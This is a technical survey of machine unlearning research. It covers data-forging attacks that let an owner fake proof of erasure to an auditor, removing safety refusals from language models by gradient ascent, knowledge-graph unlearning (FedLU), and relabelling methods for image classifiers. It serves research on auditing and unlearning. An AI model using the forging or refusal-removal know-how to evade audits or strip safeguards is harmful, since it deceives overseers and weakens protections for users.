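Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights alone can never show whether its owner has removed a sample. Training programs usually average the gradients of a small batch of samples at each step, and different batches can have the same average. For example, a batch of two samples that would move a weight by 1 and 3 moves it by 2, and so does a batch of two samples that would each move it by 2.

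A dishonest owner can exploit this. Suppose an auditor asks for a record of every training step as proof that a certain sample was not used. In the real record, the owner replaces each batch that contains the sample with another batch that has nearly the same effect. The record now appears to show training without the sample, though the owner has not changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a castle from borrowed Lego. When a friend asks for a block back, the builder leaves the castle alone and returns an identical block from someone else.

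A definition of erasure might require only that the model's weights could have arisen without the sample. If the same weights can arise with or without it, the model's owner can meet that definition by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a sample has been unlearned depends on the procedure, not the weights, so an auditor has to check what the owner did.

This problem is less serious for the formula of Golatkar and colleagues, which compares the distributions of weights that two procedures might produce. An owner who trains normally on everything and then does nothing would generally fail it, even if training on the retain set alone could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues answer that an owner could also make the distributions match by rigging the choice of batches. The auditor would again have to check the procedure to detect that.

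Forging is also harder in practice than in theory. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights vary when someone honestly repeats a training step. Rounding changes them by at most about a millionth at standard precision on the same hardware. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the errors in forged steps were at least 10,000 times as large as those in honest ones. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why forging is hard, which is that batches that could replace the original are extremely rare under realistic conditions.

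However, an erasure request may concern only one sample, which is the easiest case to forge because the other 99 samples in a batch of 100 can stay. Suliman and colleagues found that, with low-precision arithmetic, the error from replacing a single sample was sometimes no larger than ordinary rounding error. At other points in training it was much larger, and the owner has to forge every step that used the sample, so an auditor with the full training record would probably catch current attacks. An auditor with only the final weights would have no training steps to check. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that an owner carried out the unlearning procedure, with defences against two known ways of forging.

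### The order of training

Developers train language models in stages, for example first on general text, then on instructions, then on safety. Two copies that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues ask whether one unlearning method that uses only gradients from the forget set can make both copies match the same retrained model. They prove that gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set, cannot do this in general for linear models.

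Gradient ascent can push two copies of a model apart. Suppose the model has one weight, w, and its loss on the forget set is (w − y)², where y is the label. A step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes w to w + 2η(w − y), which multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 + 2η. If η is 0.05, the difference grows by 10% per step. Copies that start 0.01 apart are 1.17 apart after 50 steps, so they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

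Yu and colleagues found the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained copies on the same four datasets, varied when the safety data came, and then tried to remove the safety data. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the trained refusals by 7.9 if the model had learned them first, and by 0.18 if it had learned them last. Safety data learned last was also the slowest to remove in most other models and with most other methods. The change in accuracy on school mathematics also differed between copies by more than 20 percentage points.

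The theorem assumes a single retrained model as the target for both copies. But if training order matters, retraining without the forget set will also give different results for different orders. Each copy could then have its own target, so their divergence alone would not prove that either had failed to match its target. A method that ignores the training history still could not determine which target to use. Yu and colleagues also leave out methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training or come with a formal guarantee.

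Their proof also does not carry over to training on wrong labels. In the one-weight model, each step towards a fixed wrong label multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 − 2η, so the difference shrinks. But with more weights, training on the forget set cannot change differences in directions where its gradients have no component. Two copies could therefore give the same wrong answers on the forget set while still differing in what remains from their earlier training.

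## An unlearning method modelled on interference and decay

*Heterogeneous Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding Learning and Unlearning* (Zhu, Li and Hu, 2023) describes FedLU, which includes an unlearning method whose two steps are based on interference and decay, the two rival explanations of forgetting. The first step, "retroactive interference", confuses a model about the facts it should forget. The second, "passive decay", trains it on the facts it should keep. Zhu and colleagues write that the first step erases the model's memories of the forgotten facts, but they tested only the model's answers.

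### How the model stores facts

FedLU works on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (CJ McCollum, plays for, Portland Trail Blazers). Some facts need removing because they are private or out of date. This one went out of date when the basketball player moved to the New Orleans Pelicans.

A knowledge graph embedding gives every person, thing and relation a vector, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. A formula turns the three vectors of a fact into a score, which should be high for true facts and low for false ones. Zhu and colleagues used three such models. The simplest, TransE, scores a fact by distance:

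score = −‖head + relation − tail‖

Suppose McCollum's vector is (2, 1) and the vector for "plays for" is (1, 3). They add up to (3, 4). If the Trail Blazers' vector is also (3, 4), the distance is 0, so the score is 0, the highest TransE can give. A team at (6, 8) is 5 away, so it scores −5. The other two models also compute a score from the vectors, but RotatE treats a relation as a rotation and ComplEx multiplies the vectors.

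A program finds out whom McCollum plays for by scoring all possible tails and ranking them. Top-rank accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the correct tail comes first.

Deleting a fact from the graph takes one line of code, but training on that fact has already changed three vectors that many other facts also use.

FedLU also has to work in federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. Each client keeps two versions of the vector for every person or thing in its graph. The local version stays with the client, while the global version goes to a server, which averages it with the other clients' global versions and sends back the result. Each version is also trained to imitate the other's scores, a technique called distillation. A client that wants to forget a fact therefore has to change both versions.

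### Confusion followed by rehearsal

In ordinary training, the program pairs each true fact with n false ones that have the same head and relation but a different tail. Zhu and colleagues used 256. If S is the score of the true fact and S₁ to Sₙ are the scores of the false ones, the loss is

−log σ(S) − (1/n) × sum of log σ(−Sᵢ)

where σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Reducing this loss raises the true fact's score and lowers the others.

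Hard confusion changes one sign, so that the program treats the fact it should forget as false too:

hard confusion = −log σ(−S) − (1/n) × sum of log σ(−Sᵢ)

Zhu and colleagues worried that this alone would pollute the vectors and leave a trace by which an attacker could recognise the forgotten facts. They therefore added soft confusion, which is the average distance between the fact's score and the scores of the false ones:

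soft confusion = (1/n) × sum of |Sᵢ − S|

The program minimises hard confusion plus 0.1 times soft confusion, plus a distillation term that keeps the local and global vectors in step.

Suppose a ComplEx model, which can give positive scores, gives the Trail Blazers a 3 and two wrong teams −1 each. The table shows the losses as the Trail Blazers' score falls. It assumes the wrong teams stay at −1 and leaves out distillation.

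| Score of the Trail Blazers | Hard confusion | Soft confusion | Hard + 0.1 × soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.0 | 3.76 |
| −1 | 0.63 | 0.0 | 0.63 |
| −2.2 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| −5 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 0.72 |

The hard confusion loss keeps shrinking as the Trail Blazers' score falls, so it sets no lower limit on that score. Soft confusion adds a limit, and the combined loss is lowest when the score is about −2.2, a little below the scores of the wrong teams.

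Neither term accounts for what a retrained model would predict. If the graph also lists McCollum as a teammate of several Trail Blazers players, a retrained model might well predict his team correctly. Ranking the correct team below random wrong answers would then overshoot the standard.

In the "passive decay" step, the program goes back to ordinary training, with distillation, on only the retained facts. This repairs damage from the first step. Zhu and colleagues say that the distillation also suppresses the activation of the forgotten facts, which suggests that the first step may not have erased them.

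### Forgotten facts that rank too low

Zhu and colleagues tested FedLU on FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts, which they divided among three, five or ten clients. Each client had to forget a random 1% of its training facts, and unlearning took ten passes. The table gives top-rank accuracy, in percent, for the local vectors with three clients. No model trained on the test facts.

| Model | Forgotten facts: before → after FedLU | Forgotten facts: retrained | Test facts: before → after FedLU | Test facts: retrained |
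|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 38.86 → 13.23 | 21.10 | 21.27 → 21.04 | 20.86 |
| ComplEx | 59.16 → 6.26 | 17.60 | 25.38 → 23.49 | 16.70 |
| RotatE | 64.54 → 19.65 | 25.17 | 26.80 → 26.66 | 25.87 |

The method did little damage to other knowledge. Accuracy on the test facts fell by 1.89 percentage points with ComplEx and by less than a quarter of a point with the other two models.

The retrained models ranked the forgotten facts about as well as the test facts, as one would expect, since they had trained on neither. Facts in a graph help predict one another, as Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, so a model can infer some it never saw. Zhu and colleagues instead conclude that retraining cannot achieve complete forgetting, and that FedLU's lower scores show more thorough erasure.

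By the usual standard, the lower scores are errors. FedLU was less accurate than the retrained model on forgotten facts in all 18 comparisons, which cover three models, three numbers of clients, and both local and global vectors.

The retrained local models are not an ideal benchmark, because each client retrained alone, whereas the original models had also learned from other clients. The ComplEx figure of 16.70% looks especially doubtful. A ComplEx model trained alone on all of a client's training facts scored 23.85% on the test facts, and removing 1% of the training facts should hardly have lowered the score that much. But the overshoot is larger against a better benchmark. For the global vectors, the retrained model learned from all clients' remaining facts together. With ComplEx, it ranked 25.63% of the forgotten facts first, compared with 5.72% after FedLU.

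One could defend the low scores by saying that the client wants the model to stop giving the fact at all, even if it could infer it from other facts. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this unlearning rather than untraining. The right comparison would then be a model trained without those other facts too, but many of them stay in the graph when the forget set is a random 1%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran FedLU with each kind of confusion removed in turn. The table shows top-rank accuracy on the forgotten facts, again in percent and for the local vectors.

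| Model | Full FedLU | Without hard confusion | Without soft confusion | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 13.23 | 17.32 | 15.87 | 21.10 |
| ComplEx | 6.26 | 19.94 | 7.71 | 17.60 |
| RotatE | 19.65 | 34.23 | 21.59 | 25.17 |

They conclude that hard confusion causes most of the unlearning and that soft confusion refines it. The figures support this if lower values are better. But if the target is the retrained model, full FedLU is never the closest version, and removing soft confusion brings all three models closer to the retrained one. Soft confusion was meant to prevent excessive unlearning, but here it increased it. The worked example suggests that this is because soft confusion helps push a score down until it falls below the scores of the wrong answers, and only then holds it up.

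Soft confusion was also supposed to protect against membership inference, but Zhu and colleagues report no such attack in the paper or its appendices, and no relearning test. Their figures suggest that an attacker might succeed. After FedLU, ComplEx ranked 23.49% of the test facts first but only 6.26% of the forgotten ones. A suspiciously low rank can reveal that a fact was deleted, which is known as the Streisand effect.

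A forgotten fact may also have left traces with other clients, since they learned from the global vectors it helped to shape. The reported scores would not show these traces because the clients have different relations. Another client has no vector for the forgotten fact's relation, so it cannot score the fact.

Later researchers disagree about whether scoring below the retrained model on forgotten facts counts as success. *Learn to Unlearn* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally requires the lower score. Its method replaces the vectors of forgotten items with generated ones, and with TransE it ranked 10.4% of the forgotten facts first, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. *Federated Knowledge Graph Unlearning via Diffusion Model* (Liu and Fang, 2024) keeps FedLU's distillation but replaces confusion with noisy copies of the vectors. It states that the result should match a retrained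 model, yet treats a drop from the original scores as proof that the knowledge is completely gone. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats similarity to the retrained model as the ideal.

### How well the comparison with human memory holds

Retroactive interference requires new learning. People who forget house–rent in the word-pair experiment have learned house–lease in the meantime. The equivalent for McCollum would be to teach the model that he plays for the Pelicans. Hard confusion instead trains the model to treat the Trail Blazers and 256 other tails as wrong, without teaching it a new answer. The other tails only have to be absent from the client's graph, so they could include the Pelicans if nobody has added that fact yet.

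The ratio rule makes the difference clear. For distillation, FedLU converts scores into chances:

chance of the fact = e^S ÷ (e^S + e^S₁ + … + e^Sₙ)

This is the ratio rule, with e^S as the strength of each answer. In the ComplEx example, with scores of 3, −1 and −1, the chance of "Trail Blazers" is 0.96. There are two ways to bring it down:

- **A rival answer:** Raise one of the other teams from −1 to 5 and leave the Trail Blazers at 3. Their chance falls to 0.12.
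- **Hard confusion:** Lower the Trail Blazers from 3 to −2.2 and leave the other teams alone. Their chance falls to 0.13.

The rival answer causes forgetting through response competition, while hard confusion weakens the old answer itself. Melton and Irwin called this weakening unlearning and compared it to extinction. *Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) later used a method closer to A-D learning, training a model to prefer a substitute tail to the forgotten one.

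Extinguished responses often return, so if hard confusion resembles extinction, it may not erase what was learned. The analogy does not establish that the same will happen in an embedding, but it suggests testing whether the learned information can return after confusion.

The geometry of TransE gives a more direct reason for doubt. TransE stores no separate link between McCollum and his team that could weaken. Suppose confusion lowers the score from 0 to −5 by moving the Trail Blazers from (3, 4) to (6, 8). McCollum's vector and the relation still add up to (3, 4), where the team used to be. The vectors of the team's other players, added to the relation, give roughly the same point, so further training on those players would tend to pull the team back, and McCollum's old answer would return with it. This is only one possible case, since confusion could also move McCollum's own vector. But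 Fazel and colleagues trace the return of forgotten facts to vectors shared between facts, in what they believe is the first relearning study of such embeddings.

The second step has little in common with decay. A model's vectors do not fade with disuse, and in this step FedLU rehearses other facts. Zhu and colleagues cite *Decay happens* as their source, but in that paper Hardt and colleagues propose that decay is active, not passive.

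Rehearsal could still cause forgetting. Anderson's students forgot "banana" after practising "orange", and training on a retained fact might similarly suppress a forgotten one with the same head and relation. It could also do the opposite, as in Hinton and Plaut's network, which regained old answers when they retrained it on others. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only after the whole procedure and never ran it without the decay step, so their results do not show whether rehearsal deepened the forgetting or partly reversed it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) repeats their explanation in terms of interference and decay without testing it.

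### Methods based on other theories of forgetting

*Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) builds on active forgetting, the idea that certain brain cells release dopamine to break down the engram of a memory. In its method, Forsaken, a program takes the role of these cells by generating changes to the network's weights. After each change, the program checks the network's answers on the forget set and adjusts the next change.

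Forsaken does not train towards wrong labels. Its target is the network's average answer to data it has never seen. To make a network that reads digits forget some odd pictures, for example, the owner could show it letters of the alphabet and record how unsure it is. The program then minimises

KL(answers on the forget set, typical answers to unseen data) + λ × sum of ωᵢ × |change in weight i|

The second part penalises changes to the weights that matter most for a small sample of data the network should keep. The term ωᵢ measures how much weight i matters. In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures lost 8.54 percentage points of accuracy without this penalty and 3.34 points with it. The network forgot just as much with the penalty as without it.

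This target is closer to a retrained model's output than "false" or a random label is. But because it is an average, it doesn't capture how a retrained model's confidence varies from picture to picture.

Liu and colleagues measured success by the forgetting rate, which is the share of samples identified as training data by a membership inference attack before unlearning that were no longer identified afterwards. In one test, they added 200 mislabelled pictures from another collection to the CIFAR-10 training data, and the attack initially identified 168 of them. Forsaken took 15 seconds and had a forgetting rate of 97.6%, which left about four pictures that the attack could still identify. Retraining took 18 minutes and had a forgetting rate of 93.5%, which left about eleven.

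The retrained network had never seen any of the 200 pictures, so the eleven were false alarms. A perfect forgetting rate would therefore mean overshooting, as with FedLU's low scores. The evidence for Forsaken is stronger in other respects. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that also had access to the network's internals, and found nearly the same forgetting rate, 97.0%. However, they did not try to bring the samples back by further training, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out indirect traces.

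Other researchers turned decay into part of the network. In 2017 Cano-Córdoba and colleagues proposed forgetting layers, whose weights shrink over time, as a theoretical model of human forgetting. Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built them for unlearning in *Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks*. The weights shrink by a factor based on Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve:

φ(t) = e^(−t/τ)

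Here t is time and τ sets how slowly the weights shrink. In a network with one hidden layer, this shrinking only multiplies the final output by φ².

Shrinking every score by the same factor creates two problems for unlearning. First, the order of the scores stays the same. Scores of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" become 3 and 1, so the network still answers "cat", and anyone who knows the factor can recover the original scores. Second, the factor depends only on time, so it weakens what the network learned from the retain set as much as what it learned from the forget set.

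Hatua and colleagues also tried giving each unit its own rate, for example based on how active it was. This can change the order of the scores but does not single out the forget set. They alternated two passes of ordinary training with four passes in which the forgetting layers were active, and repeated this five times on small images of digits and clothing. Accuracy rose and fell in a pattern they compare to Ebbinghaus's curve.

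That resemblance is weak support for decay, since Underwood blamed much of Ebbinghaus's rapid forgetting on interference from earlier lists.

For the pictures of clothing, Hatua and colleagues found moments when the network was 95% accurate and a membership inference attack scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But they used the attack's score to choose those moments and did not compare the network with a retrained model, so the result does not show that the forget set had lost its influence.

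Xu and Strohmer (2025) use psychology more cautiously in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*. They draw on experiments in which people deliberately suppress a memory or are told to forget a list. They describe the results as reduced accessibility, which leaves open whether the memory is still stored. Their method blurs the difference the forget set makes while reinforcing performance on the task. It limits how much an auditor can learn from the model about whether the forget set was in the training data. The auditor needs only the model's observable outputs and the original data, so the check does not cover information that may remain in the weights.

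## Confusing an image classifier with wrong labels, nearby labels and noise

An engineer can confuse an image classifier by changing either a training picture's label or the picture itself. Most methods change the label. They differ mainly in how they choose the wrong label, and this choice affects how much else the network forgets.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog, 0.03 for deer and 0.01 for truck. The network's owner wants it to forget this photograph, or perhaps cats altogether.

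### Random wrong labels

The simplest method replaces "cat" with a label drawn at random from the other classes and continues training. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives the loss in a form that many recent methods share:

loss = average of ℓ(answer, random wrong label) over the forget set + λ × average of ℓ(answer, true label) over the retain set

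The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. If the program draws "truck" for the cat, the loss starts at −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and falls as the network assigns "truck" a higher probability. The second term is for rehearsing the other pictures, and λ sets its weight.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh describe an early version of unlearning with wrong labels in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). To remove a whole class, they give every picture in it a random wrong label. To remove a few pictures, they replace each one in the training data with a few copies that have random wrong labels. They call this method "unlearning". Their "amnesiac unlearning" is a different method, in which the owner records how each batch changes the weights and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the unwanted data. They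 acknowledge that this does not reproduce a retrained model. Accuracy also drops quickly if the owner undoes more than about 1% of the batches, though a little further training restores it.

Relabelling worked quickly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. After five passes, the network recognised almost none of the pictures in the forgotten class, while a copy that continued training on the other classes still recognised about 40% of them after ten passes. In a separate test on individual pictures, a membership inference attack identified 97% of them as training data before relabelling and none after one pass.

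Graves and colleagues did not compare these results with those of a network trained from scratch, so a score of zero may be too low. They also warn that such attacks do not measure how much information a network has kept.

If the program draws a new random label on every pass, the average loss is lowest when the network gives all the wrong classes equal probability. This is an odd target, because a network that was never trained on cats would be unlikely to give "dog" and "truck" equal probability when shown a cat. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses a version with two classes in which the label is a coin flip. The label is then right half the time, and with the usual loss the best output is a probability of one half for each class.

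### The nearest wrong label

*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) examined how a retrained network classifies pictures from a class it has never seen. The network put most of them in particular other classes, near the edges of those classes. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a network that labels the parts of a picture, which could label a dog as a cat or a cow after retraining without dogs.

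Chen and colleagues' method, Boundary Shrink, imitates this by looking for the class just across the boundary from each forgotten picture:

1. The program calculates, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss for "cat".
2. It changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction. In symbols, x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).
3. It runs the original network on the altered picture, x′, and notes the answer, in this case "dog".
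4. It trains the network on the unaltered photograph with the label "dog", which means minimising ℓ(answer to x, "dog").

The first two steps come from adversarial attacks, which fool a network with changes too small for people to notice. Boundary Shrink can use a larger ε because its changes can be noticeable. However, one large step may skip past the nearest class, and if ε is too small, the network will still answer "cat". *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) replaces the step with a search for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, and lets the owner choose which wrong class to use.

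When Chen and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network forget one class, its test accuracy on the other nine fell from 84.83% to 83.13% with Boundary Shrink and to 81.81% with random labels. The difference was larger with photographs of ten celebrities. After forgetting one of them, the network recognised the others in 99.72% of test photographs with Boundary Shrink and 95.14% with random labels.

A program can also find a similar label without altering the picture. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, do this for networks whose weights engineers have rounded to a few bits each so that they fit on small devices. Such weights can take few values, and Tong and colleagues argue that this makes the networks more sensitive to unsuitable labels. For each wrong class k, they calculate

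distance of k = |chance of k − chance of the true label|

and choose the class with the smallest distance. For the cat, the distances are 0.84 for dog, 0.87 for deer and 0.89 for truck, so the new label is "dog".

They train on the relabelled pictures and the retain set together, and give less weight to whichever has larger gradients. For example, if the forget set's gradients are three times as large, the forget set gets a weight of 0.25 and the retain set gets 0.75.

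Tong and colleagues tested this on a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures. Accuracy on the retain set was 2.09 percentage points below that of a retrained model with similar labels, and 3.52 points below without them.

Their explanation for this is doubtful. They argue that training on the similar label moves the weights in almost the same direction as training on the true label, with a cosine close to 1, but they did not measure the cosine. If they were right, training on "dog" would strengthen "cat". With only two classes, the cosine is exactly −1, because anything that raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other.

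The rule can also stop choosing similar labels as training proceeds, because the program reapplies it before every pass. Suppose the network has begun to forget and now gives the photograph a probability of 0.90 for dog, 0.05 for cat, 0.04 for truck and 0.01 for deer. The probability for truck is now closest to the one for cat, so the program would relabel the cat as a truck. Choosing the most likely wrong class would avoid this.

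### Noise under the old label

Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, keep the label and change the picture. Their method, UNSIR, needs none of the forgotten pictures, which helps an owner who has already deleted them. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, describes how it works. For the class "cat", the steps are:

- **Noise:** With the network's weights fixed, the program adjusts an image of noise, N, to maximise ℓ(answer to N, "cat"). The result is an image that the network considers as unlike a cat as possible.
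- **Impair:** The program now changes the weights to reduce the same loss, so the network learns to call the noise "cat".
- **Repair:** The program trains the network on the retain set for a few passes to restore its other answers.

The network forgets the photograph of the cat even though the photograph plays no part in this training. The linear unit with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its weights are (1, 0) and the photograph is (1, 0), so the photograph's score for "cat" is 1. Of all inputs of length 1, the noise (−1, 0) has the lowest score, −1. Training the unit to give this noise a score of 1, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights by (−1, 0) to (0, 0), and the photograph's score drops to 0. The noise is the opposite of the photograph, so raising the score of one lowers the score of the other. With a learning rate of 1, the photograph's score would fall to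 −1.

Relabelling the photograph corresponds to learning A-D after A-B in the word-pair experiment, since the network learns a new response to the old cue. UNSIR instead teaches the old response to a new cue, which corresponds to C-B.

UNSIR builds its noise from the label alone and cannot single out particular cats, so *Representation Unlearning* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison on randomly chosen pictures. UNSIR's repair step also requires retained data. A later method, GKT, replaces these data with a second kind of noise, designed to minimise the error. More recently, *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, by Song, Yang and colleagues, introduced a method for owners who have a few retained pictures and none of the pictures to be forgotten.

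### How damage spreads to similar pictures

With cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes every class's score up or down in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability. The table shows this push for the cat photograph.

| New label | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | −0.90 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.99 |
| Dog | −0.90 | +0.94 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The first push away from "cat" is equally strong with either label. The label only determines which other class gains.

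In the last layer, the same pushes affect every other picture in proportion to K, which measures how much training on one input changes the answer to another. The network represents cats and dogs similarly, so K between them tends to be large. Relabelling a cat as a truck therefore also makes the network more likely to mistake dogs for trucks, while relabelling it as a dog harmlessly strengthens the correct answer for dogs. This explains why a similar label does less damage when the owner removes every cat.

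But the damage remains. Deer that look somewhat like cats will also start to look more like dogs to the network. Zhou and colleagues plotted a network's representations of pictures after Boundary Shrink and found that those of some retained classes had scattered.

The problem is worse if the owner wants to remove only twenty cats, because training on any wrong label also lowers the other cats' scores for "cat". Training on a substitute picture has the same problem. A close substitute interferes strongly with the photograph but also with every other similar picture, while a distant one barely affects the photograph.

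A similar label may also leave more of the old learning in place. In Barnes and Underwood's experiment, people recalled an old response better when the new one was close to it in meaning. A network may likewise need to change very little to classify a picture of a cat as "dog". Similar labels could then do less damage partly because they erase less. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that linear probes still identified 36% to 78% of the pictures in classes that Boundary Shrink had removed.

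In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023) try to stop the damage from spreading to what the network learned from retained pictures. Their program finds the main directions of the retained pictures' representations and removes those directions from every update. After forgetting 500 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, a network had a test error of 9.86%, compared with 9.78% for a retrained model. Forgetting took 88 seconds, while retraining took 1,021. However, the program cannot change anything that forgotten and retained pictures share, so Hoang and colleagues had to relax the rule in the last layer for poisoned pictures, where the network should forget the false labels and then classify the pictures correctly.

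### Keeping the rest of the answer

Zhou and colleagues trace some of the damage to the form of the target. When a program trains the network towards a target for the cat photograph, they divide the loss into two parts:

KL(target ‖ answer) = KL(cat or not cat) + chance of "not cat" in the target × KL(split among the other classes)

Each KL divergence on the right also compares the target with the network's answer. The first part makes the network forget cats. The second concerns how the network divides the remaining probability among dog, deer and truck.

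When the new label is "dog", the loss is −log(probability of dog), so it does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability between deer and truck. The original network gave deer three times the probability of truck, and nothing in the loss preserves that ratio. Such ratios contain some of what the network has learned about how classes resemble one another.

DELETE sets the probability of "cat" to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. The target for the photograph becomes dog 0.6, deer 0.3 and truck 0.1, and the program minimises the KL divergence between this target and the network's output.

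Zhou and colleagues compared the methods without giving them any retained pictures. The table shows test accuracy (%) on the remaining classes after a network forgot one class.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.31 | 77.79 |
| Retrained model | 95.20 | 77.64 |
| Random labels | 82.18 | 66.99 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.56 | 68.46 |
| DELETE | 95.03 | 76.57 |

Both relabelling methods lowered accuracy by around ten points, while DELETE lowered it by little more than one at most. Boundary Shrink did slightly better than random labels here, but not in every test. When the network had to forget two classes of CIFAR-100, it kept 60.10% accuracy on the rest with Boundary Shrink and 65.97% with random labels. Random labels also did better on CIFAR-10 when Zhou and colleagues froze the last layer and trained only the earlier ones.

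A further experiment suggests that the ratios matter. Zhou and colleagues made DELETE's target progressively flatter, so that the probabilities for dog, deer and truck became closer to equal. The network still forgot the whole class, but its accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes fell from 95.03% to 76.92%, and then to 18.81% with the flattest target.

Rehearsal can also prevent most of the damage from removing a whole class. Tong and colleagues used random labels to remove a CIFAR-10 class while also training on the retained data. Their network scored 93.74% on the test images, slightly above the retrained model's 93.34%. DELETE is therefore most useful to owners who no longer have the retained data.

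DELETE's target still comes from the original network, which learned from the forgotten photograph. A model retrained without the photograph might divide the probability among dog, deer and truck differently. Setting the probability of "cat" to zero also makes sense only if the network should forget all cats.

### Relabelling only the borderline pictures

In *PeriUn*, a 2026 conference paper, Yoo, Han and colleagues study the removal of individual pictures from classes that the network keeps. They trained networks on all the pictures, trained new ones without 3,000 chosen at random, and compared the answers picture by picture. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks still classified 92.55% of the missing pictures correctly. Most of their errors were on pictures near the boundaries between classes, about which the original networks had been least confident. Retraining hardly changed the answers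 for pictures that the original networks had classified with high confidence.

A method that relabels all 3,000 pictures therefore gives the network the wrong target for more than nine in ten of them. PeriUn ranks the pictures by the original network's confidence, relabels only the share α with the lowest confidence, and leaves the others out of the forget set. Yoo and colleagues combined it with SalUn, a 2024 method that trains on random labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

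| Method | CIFAR-10: forget set | CIFAR-10: test | CIFAR-100: forget set | CIFAR-100: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92.55 | 92.13 | 76.15 | 76.01 |
| Random labels | 80.64 | 89.70 | 48.70 | 64.95 |
| SalUn | 94.36 | 91.46 | 73.20 | 73.90 |
| SalUn with PeriUn | 93.92 | 91.60 | 76.22 | 74.62 |

All these methods had access to the retain set, yet random labels still lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 11 points. Rehearsal evidently protects other classes better than it protects the remaining pictures of the same class.

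PeriUn helped plain random labels even more than it helped SalUn. Yoo and colleagues summarise each result by taking the gaps from the retrained model in forget, retain and test accuracy, subtracting each gap from 1, and multiplying the three results. For random labels on CIFAR-100, this gives

(1 − 0.2745) × (1 − 0.0809) × (1 − 0.1106) ≈ 0.59

or 59 out of 100. Relabelling only the borderline pictures raised the score to 96.

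With SalUn, the best share to relabel was 10% for CIFAR-10, 30% for CIFAR-100 and 50% for Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection. Relabelling only 10% on CIFAR-100 gave a score of 84, compared with 95 for relabelling everything. Calculating the score requires a retrained model, which these methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

A model can match a retrained model's accuracy and still carry traces of the skipped pictures. On Yoo and colleagues' main membership inference measure for CIFAR-10, the retrained networks scored 14.75. Networks that had hardly changed after gradient ascent scored 3.74, so a low score apparently means that the attack can still identify the pictures as training data. Random labels overshot the retrained score, at 47.62. SalUn with PeriUn came much closer, at 12.02, but scored below the retrained networks, as it did in all four of their experiments. One would expect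 this from a method that leaves at least half of the forget set alone.

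## What remains inside image classifiers after confusion

Most scores reported for confusion methods measure only a network's answers. Several groups have therefore examined the representation in the layer just before the answer. Nearly all of them removed a whole class of pictures, so their results are only weak evidence about removing single photographs.

### Reading a lost class from the representation

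A linear probe can test whether a network that has unlearned airplanes still separates them from other things. A researcher freezes the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer, the probe, trained on all the original pictures with their true labels, including the airplanes. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the features it receives, so if it recognises airplanes, the earlier layers must already represent them differently from other pictures.

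Three groups probed networks that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10: Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*; Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*; and Yong and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of images from the forgotten class that the probe classified correctly.

| Network | Lee and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
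| Original | 98.40 | 94.02 | 98.20 |
| Retrained | 41.28 | 77.35 | 45.14 |
| Random labels | 98.05 | 92.49 | 74.68 |
| SalUn | 86.83 | 92.57 | – |
| Boundary Shrink | 96.71 | – | 49.38 |
| UNSIR | – | 85.29 | 54.18 |

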